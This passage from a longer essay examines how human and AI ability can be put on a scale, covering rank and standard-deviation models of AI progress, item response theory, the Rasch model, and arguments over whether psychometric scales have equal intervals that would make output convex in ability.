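| 2 | 45,500 | 7-fold |
| 3 | 2,700 | 17-fold |
| 4 | 63 | 43-fold |
| 5 | Best of about 2 Earths | 110-fold |
| 6 | Best of about 500 Earths | 290-fold |
| 7 | Best of about 400,000 Earths | 770-fold |

The models differ in how fast the share of people better than the system shrinks. After x steps, that share is 10^(−ax) in the rank model and roughly 10^(−(ax)²) in the standard-deviation model, where a is a constant. If a system has reached the level of the best person in 1,000, doubling x takes it to the level of the best in a million in the rank model and the best in a trillion in the standard-deviation model.

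Greenblatt applies both models to a year of very fast progress, in which effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) rises a millionfold. At his exchange rates, one model puts AI systems a millionfold in rank above the best human in a typical research field by the end of the year, and the other puts them about six standard deviations above. The second forecast is much higher. In a profession of 2 million, the best person from a million Earths would be only about 2.2 standard deviations above the best person on one Earth, while a system six standard deviations above would match the best person from about 3 × 10²¹ Earths.

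Above the human range, he prefers standard deviations because of the board game Go. The best Go program trainable with 10²⁵ operations might be three to eight tenfold steps of effective compute beyond the point where programs first beat the best human. He thinks it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, and that perhaps no number of Earths would produce a player good enough to match it. At his rate of a 20-fold gain in rank per tenfold step, the rank model implies that the program would match the best player from between 8,000 and 26 billion Earths. His argument against the rank model is therefore strong if the program's lead is small and weaker if it is close to eight steps. It also relies on an untestable guess about imaginary players.

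Within the human range, his evidence is mixed. Successive OpenAI reasoning models each gained about one standard deviation in programming and mathematics contests, which fits the standard-deviation model better. But AI systems have passed through the range of top humans more slowly than that model predicts, so he thinks log rank may be more accurate there. His measurements also have both defects of ranks. He compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 by converting their exam percentiles into standard scores, and warns that one gap may be misleadingly small because GPT-4 scored near the exam's ceiling. He also applies standard deviations from the general population to specific professions, and acknowledges that the size of the field could matter.

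Predicted output depends heavily on the choice of model. If output in the profession of 2 million follows a Pareto distribution with α = 2 that continues indefinitely, a system a millionfold in rank above the best human produces 1,000 times as much as that person, and a system six standard deviations above produces about 50 billion times as much. If output is exponentially distributed, the multiples are about 2 and 4.4. Greenblatt notes that the best AI researchers seem to achieve far more than the median ones, which suggests that returns do not diminish immediately. He also thinks returns could diminish sharply just beyond the human range.

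The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses the same device to define an AI researcher whose lead over the best human in a project is twice the best human's lead over the median. One imagines an endless supply of people from the process that produced the project's researchers, for instance by sampling parallel Earths, then finds the AI's percentile among them and converts it to a standard score on a bell curve. The score the AI needs depends on how many researchers the project actually has. The best of 100 people is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the median, so the AI has to reach 7.5. With 1,000 researchers it has to reach 9.7, and with 2 million about 15. The AI Futures Project therefore fixes the reference population in its similar definition of superintelligence. It defines the median professional as the median person if everyone who took the SAT, a US college admissions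 test, had trained for the job.

Fixing the population still leaves scores that no one could have. An IQ of 300 is 13.3 standard deviations above the mean, or about one person in 10⁴⁰ on a bell curve. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived, and the highest expected IQ among them is about 200. On a normed scale, an IQ of 300 therefore represents a rarity that no human population could show, and no reference sample could distinguish it from an IQ of 250 or 1,000.

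Imagining more Earths does not help if human brains have a limit. Greenblatt expects human variation to end at around seven to nine standard deviations above the median of a profession. A system beyond that limit would outperform every possible person, so its percentile would be exactly 100, and the standard score for that percentile is infinite. He answers that the bell curve describes some underlying cause of human differences, which AI developers can increase further than biology can. On that reading, a standard deviation is an amount of that cause and no longer expresses how rare a person is.

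Height can be measured without ranking people. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, was 272 cm tall. If American men average 176 cm with a standard deviation of 7 cm, he was almost 14 standard deviations above the mean, which a bell curve makes rarer than one in 10⁴⁰. The bell curve badly underestimates the chance of such a height, but Wadlow's place on the scale was still clear because he could be measured in centimeters. For IQ 300 to have a similar meaning, ability would need a unit that isn't based on counting how many people score lower.

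## Ability as a latent trait inferred from test items

Item response theory offers a unit that does not come from counting people. It places people according to which test items they can solve, and many large tests and some indexes of AI capability rely on it. Ability is a latent trait, an unobserved quantity written θ, and each item has a curve giving the chance of a correct answer at every level of θ. The simplest curve is

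P = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as θ. Only the gap between ability and difficulty matters.

| θ − b | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| −2 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| −1 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.95 |

Some items separate able from less able people more sharply than others. Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, therefore gave each item a slope a as well:

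P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

With a = 2, someone one unit above the difficulty has a 0.88 chance of answering correctly instead of 0.73. On multiple-choice items, people who don't know the answer can guess. If a share c of them guess correctly, the chance of a correct answer becomes c + (1 − c)P. This compresses the curve vertically and shifts it up, so it stays convex over the same range of ability.

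### From answers to a value of θ

Suppose a test has three items with slope 1 and difficulties −1, 0 and 1, and someone solves the two easier ones but misses the hardest. If this person's θ is 0, the chance of those answers is 0.73 × 0.50 × 0.73, or about 0.27. At θ = 1 it is 0.32, and at θ = 2 it is 0.23. The chance is highest at about θ = 0.8, which is the maximum-likelihood estimate. Multiplying the chances assumes that, among people of equal ability, solving one item doesn't make solving another more likely.

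Someone who solves all three items has no finite estimate, because the chance of three correct answers keeps rising with θ. Programs often avoid this by assuming that abilities follow a bell curve, which pulls extreme estimates towards the middle.

Analysts don't know the items' difficulties in advance either. They usually estimate the items' parameters from everyone's answers first, and then estimate each person's θ (Perrett, 2026, *Measurement Induced Confounding*). If the model holds, they can compare people who answered different items, even when one set is easier and raw totals therefore aren't comparable.

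Wright's *Solving Measurement Problems with the Rasch Model* gives a method for estimating item difficulty and ability that is simple enough to do by hand. In his example, 448 simulated people answer five items whose true difficulties run from −1 to 1. The easiest item has 321 correct answers and the hardest has 138, so the logarithms of their ratios of wrong to right answers are −0.93 and 0.81. After centering these values and correcting for the spread of ability, he gets difficulties of −0.99 and 1.01. The ability estimates for people with one, two, three and four correct answers are −1.56, −0.46, 0.46 and 1.56. Going from one correct answer to two raises the estimate by 1.10 units of θ, while going from two to three raises it by only 0.92.

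### The Rasch model and its unit

If every item has the same slope, set to 1, the result is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. The odds of success are P/(1 − P), and their logarithm is

ln(P/(1 − P)) = θ − b

The unit of θ is called a logit. One more logit of ability multiplies the odds of success on every item by e, or about 2.7, wherever the person starts. Equal steps in θ are therefore equal in their effect on the odds, though psychometricians dispute whether this amounts to real measurement. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary. Wright describes a version, 100 + 9.1θ, on which ten more points triple the odds, so people 0, 10 and 20 points above an item's difficulty solve it 50%, 75% and 90% of the time. This rescaling is affine, so it doesn't change whether output is convex in ability.

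Under the Rasch model, the number of correct answers contains all the information the test gives about θ, so it doesn't matter which items the person solved. When slopes differ, each correct answer is weighted by its item's slope, a. A one-unit increase in θ then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^a, which varies between items but is the same at every θ.

Real items often have different slopes. Birnbaum cites data on 3,805 people who took five tests of English. The correlation between success on an item and the total score, which is closely related to the slope, averaged about 0.5. It varied between items by roughly five times as much as sampling error could explain. Wright would rather select items with similar slopes than estimate a slope for each. When slopes differ, the item curves cross, so the harder of two items for one person can be the easier for another.

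### Why the answers do not fix the spacing

We can replace each person's ability θ with θ′ = g(θ), where g is any strictly increasing function, and redraw every item curve so that its height at θ′ equals its old height at θ. Each person then has the same chance of answering each item correctly as before, so both versions of the model make the same predictions, and no amount of test data can favor one over the other. Wallmark, Josefsson and Wiberg (2024), in *Introducing Flexible Monotone Multiple Choice Item Response Theory Models and Bit Scales*, conclude that distances on θ have no inherent meaning.

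Birnbaum had identified more exactly what is arbitrary. Suppose three groups of people, each of uniform ability, solve an item 20%, 50% and 80% of the time. We can assign the groups any three increasing numbers as their abilities, because this only defines the curve for that item. But the curve for a second item then depends on how often each group solves it. The claim that a single scale makes all the item curves logistic could therefore be false, and we can test it. If the claim is true, the log-odds of success on any item must be a straight-line function of the log-odds on any other. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (Choi, 2026) uses this condition to tell whether two models differ only in their labels.

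If the items pass this test, and we insist on logistic curves, only affine rescalings of θ remain. The data do not require us to insist on them, however. Birnbaum presents the logistic curve partly as a convenient approximation to an older one, the cumulative bell curve. With a suitable choice of unit, the two never differ by more than 0.01 in the chance of success, but they imply very different spacing far from the item's difficulty:

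| Chance of success | Units above difficulty, logistic curve | Units above difficulty, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| 99.9999% | 13.8 | 8.1 |

Going from one failure in a thousand to one in a million takes 6.9 units on the logistic curve and 2.8 on the other. Finding out which curve fits a single item better at that level would take an enormous number of answers. In practice, test makers use harder items to measure very able people. This gives them a better basis for spacing those people on the scale, but only if they assume that the harder items' curves have the same shape.

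Analysts can also choose the distribution of θ first and let the item curves take whatever shape fits the data. A bell curve gives θ the spacing of a normed score, while a uniform distribution makes it a percentile. *Extended Asymptotic Identifiability of Nonparametric Item Response Models* (2023) uses the uniform version and describes it as one possible parameterization. Newer models also leave this choice open. In *Microstate Response Model*, Lee and Jo (2026) let an item's slope and difficulty change with ability, and find that the data determine both only after someone prescribes an ability scale.

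### Lord's rescaling

In *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory* (1974), Frederic Lord, a psychometrician at the Educational Testing Service, fitted logistic curves to the six data sets available to him and found that harder items had significantly steeper slopes. He considered this correlation unpleasant and showed that a suitable transformation of the ability scale could remove it. He published the result in *Psychometrika* in 1975.

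A transformation can do this because stretching part of the scale flattens the curves there. If θ′ = g(θ), an item with slope a and difficulty b has, on the new scale, slope a/g′(b) at its difficulty. Suppose slopes rise with difficulty as e^(0.3b). Items with difficulties of −1, 0, 1 and 2 then have slopes of 0.74, 1, 1.35 and 1.82. On the scale θ′ = e^(0.3θ)/0.3, all four slopes are 1. The difficulties become 2.5, 3.3, 4.5 and 6.1, so the gaps between them, which were equal on the old scale, widen towards the top.

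If output grows by 35% with each unit of θ, it is convex in θ but linear in θ′. If output is linear in θ, it is concave in θ′. Both scales fit the test answers equally well. The only reason to prefer θ′ is to give hard and easy items similar slopes, and the reason to prefer θ is that its curves are logistic.

### One problem

The chance of solving a single problem is the simplest kind of output, since it is the average number of successes per attempt. With slope 1, the derivatives of P with respect to θ are

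P′ = P(1 − P) and P″ = P(1 − P)(1 − 2P)

The second derivative is positive when P is below one half, so P is convex in θ below the problem's difficulty and concave above it. In the first table, the gains from one row to the next rise and then fall (0.07, 0.15, 0.23, 0.23, 0.15 and 0.07).

Now measure ability by ξ = e^θ, and let β = e^b be the difficulty on the same scale. The chance becomes

P = ξ/(ξ + β)

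Its second derivative with respect to ξ is −2β/(ξ + β)³, which is always negative, so the curve is concave. For a problem with β = 1, people with ξ = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 have chances of 0, 0.50, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80 of solving it, so each additional unit of ξ adds less than the one before.

The scale ξ is no stranger than θ. Rasch (1966), in *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis*, wrote his model in this form, with the easiness of an item, 1/β, in place of its difficulty. van der Linden and Barrett (2015), in *Linking Item Response Model Parameters*, call it a well-known reparameterization. A person's ξ is their odds of success on an item with β = 1. Equal steps in θ multiply those odds by a constant factor, while equal steps in ξ add a constant amount to them. Someone who says that a person's chance of solving a hard problem rises convexly with ability is implicitly measuring ability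 in equal steps of θ.

The S-shape on θ follows partly from the range of the scale. The chance of a correct answer must stay between 0 and 1, but θ has no lower or upper end. An increasing curve that was concave everywhere on θ would eventually fall below 0, and one that was convex everywhere would eventually rise above 1. Every item curve on θ must therefore be convex in one part and concave in another. The ξ scale starts at 0, so the curve can be concave throughout.

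### Many problems of different difficulty

Output often means the number of problems solved, and its average is the sum of the chances of solving each problem attempted. Suppose a field has 1 problem of difficulty 0, 2 of difficulty 1, 4 of difficulty 2, 8 of difficulty 3 and 16 of difficulty 4, all with slope 1.

| θ | ξ | Problems solved, on average | Gain per unit of θ since the previous row | Gain per unit of ξ since the previous row |
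|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.2 | | |
| 1 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 8.4 | 3.9 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 13.9 | 5.5 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 54.6 | 20.3 | 6.3 | 0.18 |

Output is convex in θ over this range because each step up in θ brings more problems within reach than the last. If most of the problems were easy, output would be concave over the same range. Under the Rasch model, the number of problems solved is concave in ξ whatever the mix of easy and hard problems, because each problem's curve is concave in ξ and a sum of concave curves is concave.

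Choi credits Lord with showing in 1953 that no single ability scale makes the score a straight-line function of ability on every test of the same trait. If equal steps in ability add equal numbers of correct answers on one test, they will add unequal numbers on another with a different mix of item difficulties.

### Tasks with many steps

Much valuable work consists of long tasks in which one mistake can spoil the result. Suppose a task has n independent steps, each with the same chance P of success, and all of them must succeed. The chance of completing it is Pⁿ. Its second derivative with respect to θ is

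n Pⁿ (1 − P)(n − (n + 1)P)

which is positive until P = n/(n + 1). At that point the odds of success on each step are n to 1, so θ − b = ln n. For n = 1 the curve stops being convex at the difficulty itself, where the chance of success is 50%. For n = 10 it stays convex until ability is 2.3 logits above the difficulty of a step. The chance of success on each step is then 91%, and the chance of completing the task is 39%.

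| θ − b | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.044 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.281 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.615 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.834 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.935 |

As ability rises from 1 to 3 logits above the difficulty of each step, the chance of getting a single step right rises by less than a third, while the chance of completing ten steps rises fourteenfold. A person or system that seems only slightly more reliable on each step can therefore complete far more long tasks.

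The chance of completing a long task is also convex over part of the ξ scale. For a task of n steps, the curve is convex up to ξ = β(n − 1)/2, which is 4.5β for ten steps and zero for one, so the one-step curve is never convex. The ten-step curve stops being convex in ξ when the chance of completing the task reaches 13%, compared with 39% for θ, so between those two values it is convex in θ and concave in ξ. On the scale ξ¹⁰, it is concave throughout. Whichever scale is used, the chance of completing a long task, Pⁿ, is a convex function of P, the chance of getting one step right.

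Psychometricians also fit the formula Pⁿ to real tests. Samejima (2000), in *Logistic Positive Exponent Family of Models*, proposed raising the logistic curve to a power, which makes it asymmetric. One can interpret the power as the number of steps that must all succeed, as in long division. *Application of Asymmetric IRT Modeling to Discrete-Option Multiple-Choice Test Items* (2018) tests this interpretation on 648 people who took an information technology exam. The exam showed the answer options one at a time in random order, and people had to judge each one correctly until the last correct option had appeared. The random order therefore determined how many judgments an item required.

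Samejima's model fitted these answers better than one that gave each item a separate slope and difficulty for each number of options. The estimated power increased with the number of options for every item. For one item it was 0.44, 0.74, 1.11 and 2.30 with one, two, three and four options. These values would be whole numbers if the power literally counted steps, and a version of the model with power proportional to the number of options fitted worse. But more steps made items both harder and steeper, as the formula predicts.

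This may explain Lord's correlation. If a task's difficulty is the ability at which the chance of completing it is 50%, a ten-step task is 2.6 logits harder than a single step, and its curve is a third steeper at the 50% point. A test whose hard items simply have more steps would then show slopes rising with difficulty. We could keep θ and accept that hard items are steeper, or stretch the top of the scale until they are not. According to the 2018 analysis, fitting symmetric curves to items with many steps also pulls the top of the ability scale towards the mean. Output then rises more steeply near the top than it would on the scale from Samejima's model, so some of its apparent convexity could come from using the wrong item curve.

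### Bits of information

Wallmark and colleagues try to give θ a fixed spacing by using units from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, in bits. An item that a person has a 50% chance of solving has an entropy of 1 bit if we count only right and wrong answers, and one that the person is certain to solve or certain to miss has an entropy of 0. As θ rises, an item's entropy typically climbs to a peak and then falls. A person's bit score on the item is the total distance that entropy has moved, up and down, between the bottom of the scale and the person's level:

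B(θ) = ∫ |dH/dθ| dθ

where H is the item's entropy. If entropy first rises by 0.13 bits and then falls by 0.49, the score is 0.62 bits. Adding up all the items gives the score for the test. Relabeling θ leaves this total unchanged, because it does not alter the entropies through which a person passes.

The method was tried on the quantitative part of the Swedish Scholastic Aptitude Test, which 38,068 people took in October 2022. A flexible model based on a neural network gave the best test takers values of θ above 1,000, while a conventional model gave the same people values near 4. After conversion to bits, the values from the two models had very similar ranges.

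Zero on this scale is roughly the level of someone who guesses every answer, and the size of a step depends on which items are in the test. Take ten items with slope 1 and difficulty 0. The step from θ = 1 to θ = 2 is 3.1 bits, and the step from 4 to 5 is 0.7. If the ten items have difficulty 3 instead, both steps are 3.1 bits. If each step adds one unit of output, output rises at the same rate per bit in both steps on the harder test, but more than four times as fast per bit in the upper step on the easier test. We can therefore use a bit scale to decide whether output is convex only if we assume that a particular set of items is the right one, and that equal changes in uncertainty about answers are equal changes in ability.

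### Scales with fixed ends

Choi instead anchors ability at two points. In a specified domain of tasks, a person with ability 0 would fail every task and a person with ability 1 would succeed at every task. The item curve is a piece of the logistic curve, stretched vertically to run from 0 to 1 between these points. Because the stretching is affine, the curve is still convex below the item's location and concave above it.

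The approach assumes that the tasks in the domain can be listed and that both end points exist at a finite level of ability. It also needs a starting assumption about how ability is distributed, and in Choi's tests this assumption affected the estimates more than the choice of tasks did. When he kept the items the same but moved the surrounding population up by three standard deviations and refitted the model, the estimates for a fixed group of people shifted by 69% of the spread in scores, compared with 71% for a conventional model. When he kept the population the same and replaced the domain with its easier or harder half, the average estimate shifted by at most 1.5%. The scale therefore still depends mainly on who else takes the test, unless the analyst holds the item parameters fixed from one population to the next.

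Three simulations also showed no gain in measurement accuracy. Choi argues that the advantage lies in interpretation, because a claim such as "62% of mastery" refers to something specific and could turn out to be wrong. Estimates of mastery are also very uncertain on a short test. On five items from the Law School Admission Test, 298 of 1,000 people answered everything correctly, and their estimated level was 67%, 75% or 100% of mastery, depending on the estimation method.

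Fixing the ends of the scale does not determine the spacing between them. On the same five items, the model predicts that someone at 0.20 will answer 55% correctly and someone at 0.50 will answer 78%, so a person's position is not the share of the domain they can perform. Choi compares this to thermometry before physicists had a theory of temperature. They had agreed on two fixed points, but the reading halfway between them depended on the substance in the thermometer. Positions between the ends of his scale similarly depend on the mix of difficulties in the domain.

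## Whether "somewhat smarter" can mean a definite amount

Calling one person "somewhat smarter" than another means that the gap between them is small, and a gap is only small in comparison with other gaps. The scales described so far give different results for such comparisons. For example, an average pupil might have an IQ of 100, a good one 120 and a prodigy 160. In IQ points, the gap between the good pupil and the prodigy is twice the gap between the average pupil and the good one. In percentiles, the three are at 50, 91 and 99.997, so the upper gap is less than a quarter of the lower one.

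A sceptic can use such disagreements to argue that the convexity claim has no truth value:

1. Output is convex in ability only if equal steps in ability bring growing gains, so the claim presupposes that differences in ability have comparable sizes.
2. Tests put people in order of ability but do not compare the differences between them.
3. Nothing else compares those differences either.
4. The claim is therefore neither true nor false until someone chooses a scale.

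The first premise follows from the definition of convexity. One could avoid relying on it by claiming only that the best researchers publish far more than good ones, but that claim is about output alone.

The sceptic's conclusion is stronger than "nobody knows whether output is convex in ability". If ability has real intervals that psychologists have not yet found, the claim that output is convex in ability is already true or false. The sceptic therefore needs the third premise to mean that there are no facts about the relative sizes of gaps in ability, not just that nobody has a method for finding them. The conclusion does not apply to claims about particular scales, such as "output is convex in IQ points".

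### Whether ability is bell-shaped by nature

One reply is that ability itself follows a bell curve. Equal differences in standard scores would then be equal differences in ability, so the prodigy's lead over the good pupil would be twice the good pupil's lead over the average one.

Louis Thurstone's *A Method of Scaling Psychological and Educational Tests* (1925) offers what looks like evidence for this. Thurstone used Cyril Burt's records of how 3,000 London schoolchildren answered Alfred Binet's test questions, and assumed that ability follows a bell curve within each age group. The share of an age group that passes a question then determines how far the question lies from that group's average. For example, 39.1% of seven-year-olds and 68.2% of eight-year-olds passed question 40, which puts it 0.28 standard deviations above the seven-year-olds' average and 0.47 below the eight-year-olds'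 average. If both ages have the same spread, their averages are 0.75 standard deviations apart.

Thurstone did not assume equal spreads. A question must have the same place on a common scale whichever age group one uses to locate it, so

M₁ + X₁σ₁ = M₂ + X₂σ₂

where M and σ are a group's mean and standard deviation, and X is the question's distance from that mean in the group's own standard deviations. If we plot X₁ against X₂ for all the questions that two neighboring ages have in common, the points should form a straight line, and the line gives the second group's mean and spread. The points did lie close to a line for every pair of neighboring ages, with correlations above 0.97. On the resulting scale, average ability grew about as fast at 14 as at 9, and the spread widened with age.

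Thurstone argued that the plots would curve if ability were not bell-shaped at some age. The test can fail, because there may be no single scale on which two age groups both follow bell curves. But passing it does not show that the scale has equal steps, because the plots depend only on pass rates. If ability in its true units were lognormal at every age, the pass rates and plots could be the same, and Thurstone's method would have produced the logarithm of ability. A correlation of 0.97 is also weak evidence of a straight line, since the whole numbers from 1 to 10 correlate 0.97 with their squares.

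When Lewis Terman and Maud Merrill revised the Stanford-Binet test in 1937, they saw that they could get equal units only by assuming that ability follows a bell curve, and that they could not check this assumption without equal units. Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, quotes their complaint that they were "in the unfortunate position of having to assume the answer in advance". He adds that the bell shape of their scores came mainly from their choice of questions, and that other choices would have produced other shapes.

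Burt later argued that intelligence does not follow a bell curve. As *Destruction of the Normal Paradign* recounts, his papers of 1957 and 1963 reported distributions slightly more peaked than a bell curve, with a longer tail on the low side. In the 1963 paper, which analyzed about 4,500 children, he estimated that IQs above 160 are more than ten times as common as a bell curve implies. (His figures call for caution. Critics later accused him of inventing data on twins, in a scandal that Fletcher (1991), in *Science, Ideology, and the Media*, examines.)

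Even if Burt's data are sound, they don't establish the true shape of ability. He objected that followers of the psychologist Edward Thorndike argued in a circle, because they took any departure from a bell curve as proof that the units were unequal. But his own conclusion assumes the units were equal, and he had no independent evidence for that.

### Whether genes settle the matter

Genetics seems to offer a way to avoid relying on the tests. A great many genetic variants affect intelligence, most of them only slightly. If their effects add together, the total should follow a bell curve, as sums of many small independent quantities do. Burt accepted this for most of the variants but thought a few had large and mainly harmful effects, which would explain the distribution's long lower tail.

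But whether effects add up depends on the scale. Suppose 100 variants matter and each person has an even chance of carrying each one. The number of variants people carry then roughly follows a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The table compares two ways the variants might combine, with units chosen so that the average person has an ability of 50 in both.

| Variants carried | Standard deviations above the mean | Ability if each variant adds 1 unit | Ability if each variant multiplies ability by 1.1 |
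|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 55 | 1 | 55 | 81 |
| 60 | 2 | 60 | 130 |
| 65 | 3 | 65 | 209 |

Ability is bell-shaped in the third column and roughly lognormal in the last, where only its logarithm is bell-shaped. Multiplication is at least as plausible as addition if thinking depends on several processes that all have to work, so that a weakness in one reduces the value of the others. Shockley gave the same kind of explanation for how many papers scientists publish.

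Geneticists cannot decide between the two columns by studying IQ scores. The scores are normed to fit a normal distribution, so if ability is lognormal, norming amounts to taking its logarithm. Genetic variants that multiply ability would then appear to add to IQ. We would therefore expect mostly additive genetic effects on IQ under either account.

Such a finding would still show that there is a scale on which each variant makes the same difference to everyone, whatever other variants they carry. Not all causes combine in a way that allows such a scale. If a variant helped some people and harmed others, no relabeling of ability could make its effect constant. But the argument rests on how two causes combine and no longer on the bell curve.

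### Equal steps from trade-offs

Physicists can establish equal steps in weight by putting objects together. If two lumps of clay balance each other, the pair weighs twice as much as either one. Perline, Wright and Wainer (1979) note in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* that psychological attributes do not seem to combine in this way, and that people once concluded from this that psychology could never have more than ordinal scales.

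In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that the conclusion does not follow. Their theory, additive conjoint measurement, requires only that two factors jointly produce results which we can put in order. Applied to tests, it compares steps in ability by the changes in difficulty that offset them. Suppose the three pupils attempt many problems of three kinds, with these rates of success:

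| | Hard problems | Medium problems | Easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pupil | 12% | 38% | 88% |
| Good pupil | 27% | 62% | 95% |
| Prodigy | 73% | 92% | 99% |

The average pupil does better on medium problems (38%) than the good pupil does on hard ones (27%), so switching from hard to medium problems more than makes up for the gap between them. The same switch does not make up for the gap between the good pupil and the prodigy, because the good pupil does worse on medium problems (62%) than the prodigy does on hard ones (73%). The gap between the good pupil and the prodigy is therefore the larger one. This reasoning uses only the order of the percentages, not their spacing or the number of people at each level of ability.

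It does assume that success depends on a sum of ability and easiness. Write a, g and p for the abilities of the average pupil, the good pupil and the prodigy, and h, m and e for the easiness of hard, medium and easy problems. The two comparisons are then

a + m > g + h, so m − h > g − a

g + m < p + h, so m − h < p − g

and together they give p − g > g − a.

Double cancellation is a way to check the assumption. We already have a + m > g + h. The good pupil also does better on easy problems than the prodigy does on medium ones (95% against 92%), so g + e > p + m. If we add these two inequalities, g and m cancel, which leaves

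a + e > p + h

The average pupil must therefore do better on easy problems than the prodigy does on hard ones, and the table shows this (88% against 73%). If the prodigy solved 90% of the hard problems instead, the pupils and the problems would all keep their ranks, but this condition would fail. No numbers for ability and easiness would then have sums in the same order as the success rates in the table.

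Passing this check is necessary for additivity but not sufficient, as Perline and colleagues point out. Larger tables contain many sets of three rows and three columns to check, and additivity also requires further conditions that involve more rows and columns. If all these conditions hold, and the levels of ability and difficulty are fine enough, the ability numbers are fixed up to an affine rescaling. A test with this property would do more than rank people, contrary to the sceptic's second premise.

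Even then, we must choose between a sum and a product. Luce and Narens (1983) observe that a product represents such data as well as a sum does, and that classical physics conventionally uses products. We turn the sum into a product by replacing each ability with its exponential, which is the change from θ to ξ described earlier. This can reverse a comparison of gaps. Pupils at 0, 2 and 3.5 on the additive scale are at 1, 7.4 and 33 on the multiplicative scale. The upper gap is smaller than the lower on the first scale, but four times as large on the second. For the pupils in the table, the upper gap is larger on both scales. Conjoint measurement can thus establish that two steps in ability offset the same change in difficulty, but not whether to call those steps equal differences or equal ratios. Output can be convex on one scale and concave on the other.

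### The Rasch model and Michell's charge

Perline and colleagues argue that psychologists already have a practical version of this theory. In the Rasch model, the log-odds of success are the sum of a person's ability and an item's easiness, so the model is additive. It also allows for chance, which Luce and Tukey's theory does not.

They tried both approaches on data from 490 released prisoners, each scored on nine yes-or-no items related to success on parole, such as recent employment and the absence of a drug history. One program fitted the Rasch model. The other grouped people by total score and searched for the monotone rescaling that brought the groups' success rates on the items closest to a sum of a person effect and an item effect. The two sets of person estimates correlated at 0.997, so assuming a logistic curve hardly affected the spacing for these data. But the Rasch model did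 not fit fully. For six of the nine items, the estimated easiness changed significantly with people's total scores, which should not happen if the model is true.

Of the people with four favorable answers, 18% planned to live with a spouse or children, compared with 13% of those with five. This difference violates a theory that makes no allowance for error, but each group had fewer than 90 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

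Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, thinks his field has largely avoided the question. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), he calls a science pathological when its mainstream accepts a hypothesis without seriously trying to test it and without recognizing that it has done so. In psychometrics, the hypothesis is that attributes such as intelligence are quantities, and so have more structure than an order.

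*Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* (Borsboom and Mellenbergh, 2004) answered an earlier version of this charge. Borsboom and Mellenbergh accept the charge against research that adds up item scores and calls the total a measurement, but not against item response theory, whose models psychometricians regularly test and often reject. When a model doesn't fit, ability may not be a quantity, the items may draw on several abilities, or the item curves may have the wrong shape. The tests do not separate these explanations, but Borsboom and Mellenbergh argue that scientists in every field test several hypotheses together.

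They also argue that a real quantity need not satisfy double cancellation. Suppose an item leads some of the most intelligent people to imagine a more complicated answer than the test's makers intended. That item could be harder than another for very able people but easier for everyone else. Additivity would then fail, even if intelligence were a quantity and the item still provided some information about it.

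Michell (2004) reports in his reply, *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, that none of the six textbooks he examined mentions that a model might fit badly because the attribute is not a quantity. He argues that good fit doesn't prove much either, because a model can fit an attribute that has only an order. He had once written a set of attitude statements with only an order built into them, and people's responses fitted an item response model almost perfectly.

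His most striking argument is that, in the Rasch model, all the information about spacing comes from random error in pupils' answers. Suppose answers depended on ability alone, so that each pupil solved every problem below a certain difficulty and none above it. Every success rate in the table would be 0% or 100%. An answer would show only whether the pupil's ability reached the problem's difficulty, so the test could only put abilities and difficulties in order. To get spacing, psychometricians have to assume a form for the error without knowing its true form.

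Michell is right that good fit is not enough for the convexity claim, since a model with a differently spaced θ can fit equally well. But he agrees that the cancellation conditions, which require no assumption about the exact shape of error, can distinguish a quantity from a mere order. Borsboom and Mellenbergh are right that a failed check would not prove that ability lacks real intervals. It would mean only that this test does not reveal them by trade-offs, and then no one could tell whether the convexity claim is true.

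### What happens when researchers check

The checks are hard because most people answer each question only once, so nobody observes their success rates directly. *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales* (Domingue, 2014) improves a statistical method that estimates these rates while allowing for error, and applies it to a reading test designed to have equal intervals. Domingue's 2012 dissertation of the same title reports that an existing test scale seemed to satisfy the conditions under the older method but failed them under the improved one.

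The dissertation also examines the effects of applying the Rasch model to data that do not follow it. The ability estimates bunch together at the low end of the scale, so a one-point difference there represents more ability than a one-point difference higher up. As a result, output will seem to rise too steeply among the least able, and the curve will look less convex than it should. In simulated comparisons of schools and of teaching programs, however, the distortions had only small effects.

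Sample size is a further obstacle. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* finds that the method tends to miss violations in simulated data from 250 people but works quite consistently with 1,000. Many testing programs are far larger than that, so researchers could test whether their scales are interval, though they rarely do. The answer matters in practice because value-added assessment, which judges schools and teachers by their pupils' gains, assumes that equal gains anywhere on the scale represent the same amount of learning, as Ballou (2008) points out in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*.

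A test that passed every check would establish equal steps only in the ability to solve its own kind of problem. An arithmetic test and a vocabulary test could both pass but space the same people differently. Anyone claiming that output is convex in general ability would then have to choose between the two tests or find a reason to combine them.

### Gaps that have an order but no measure

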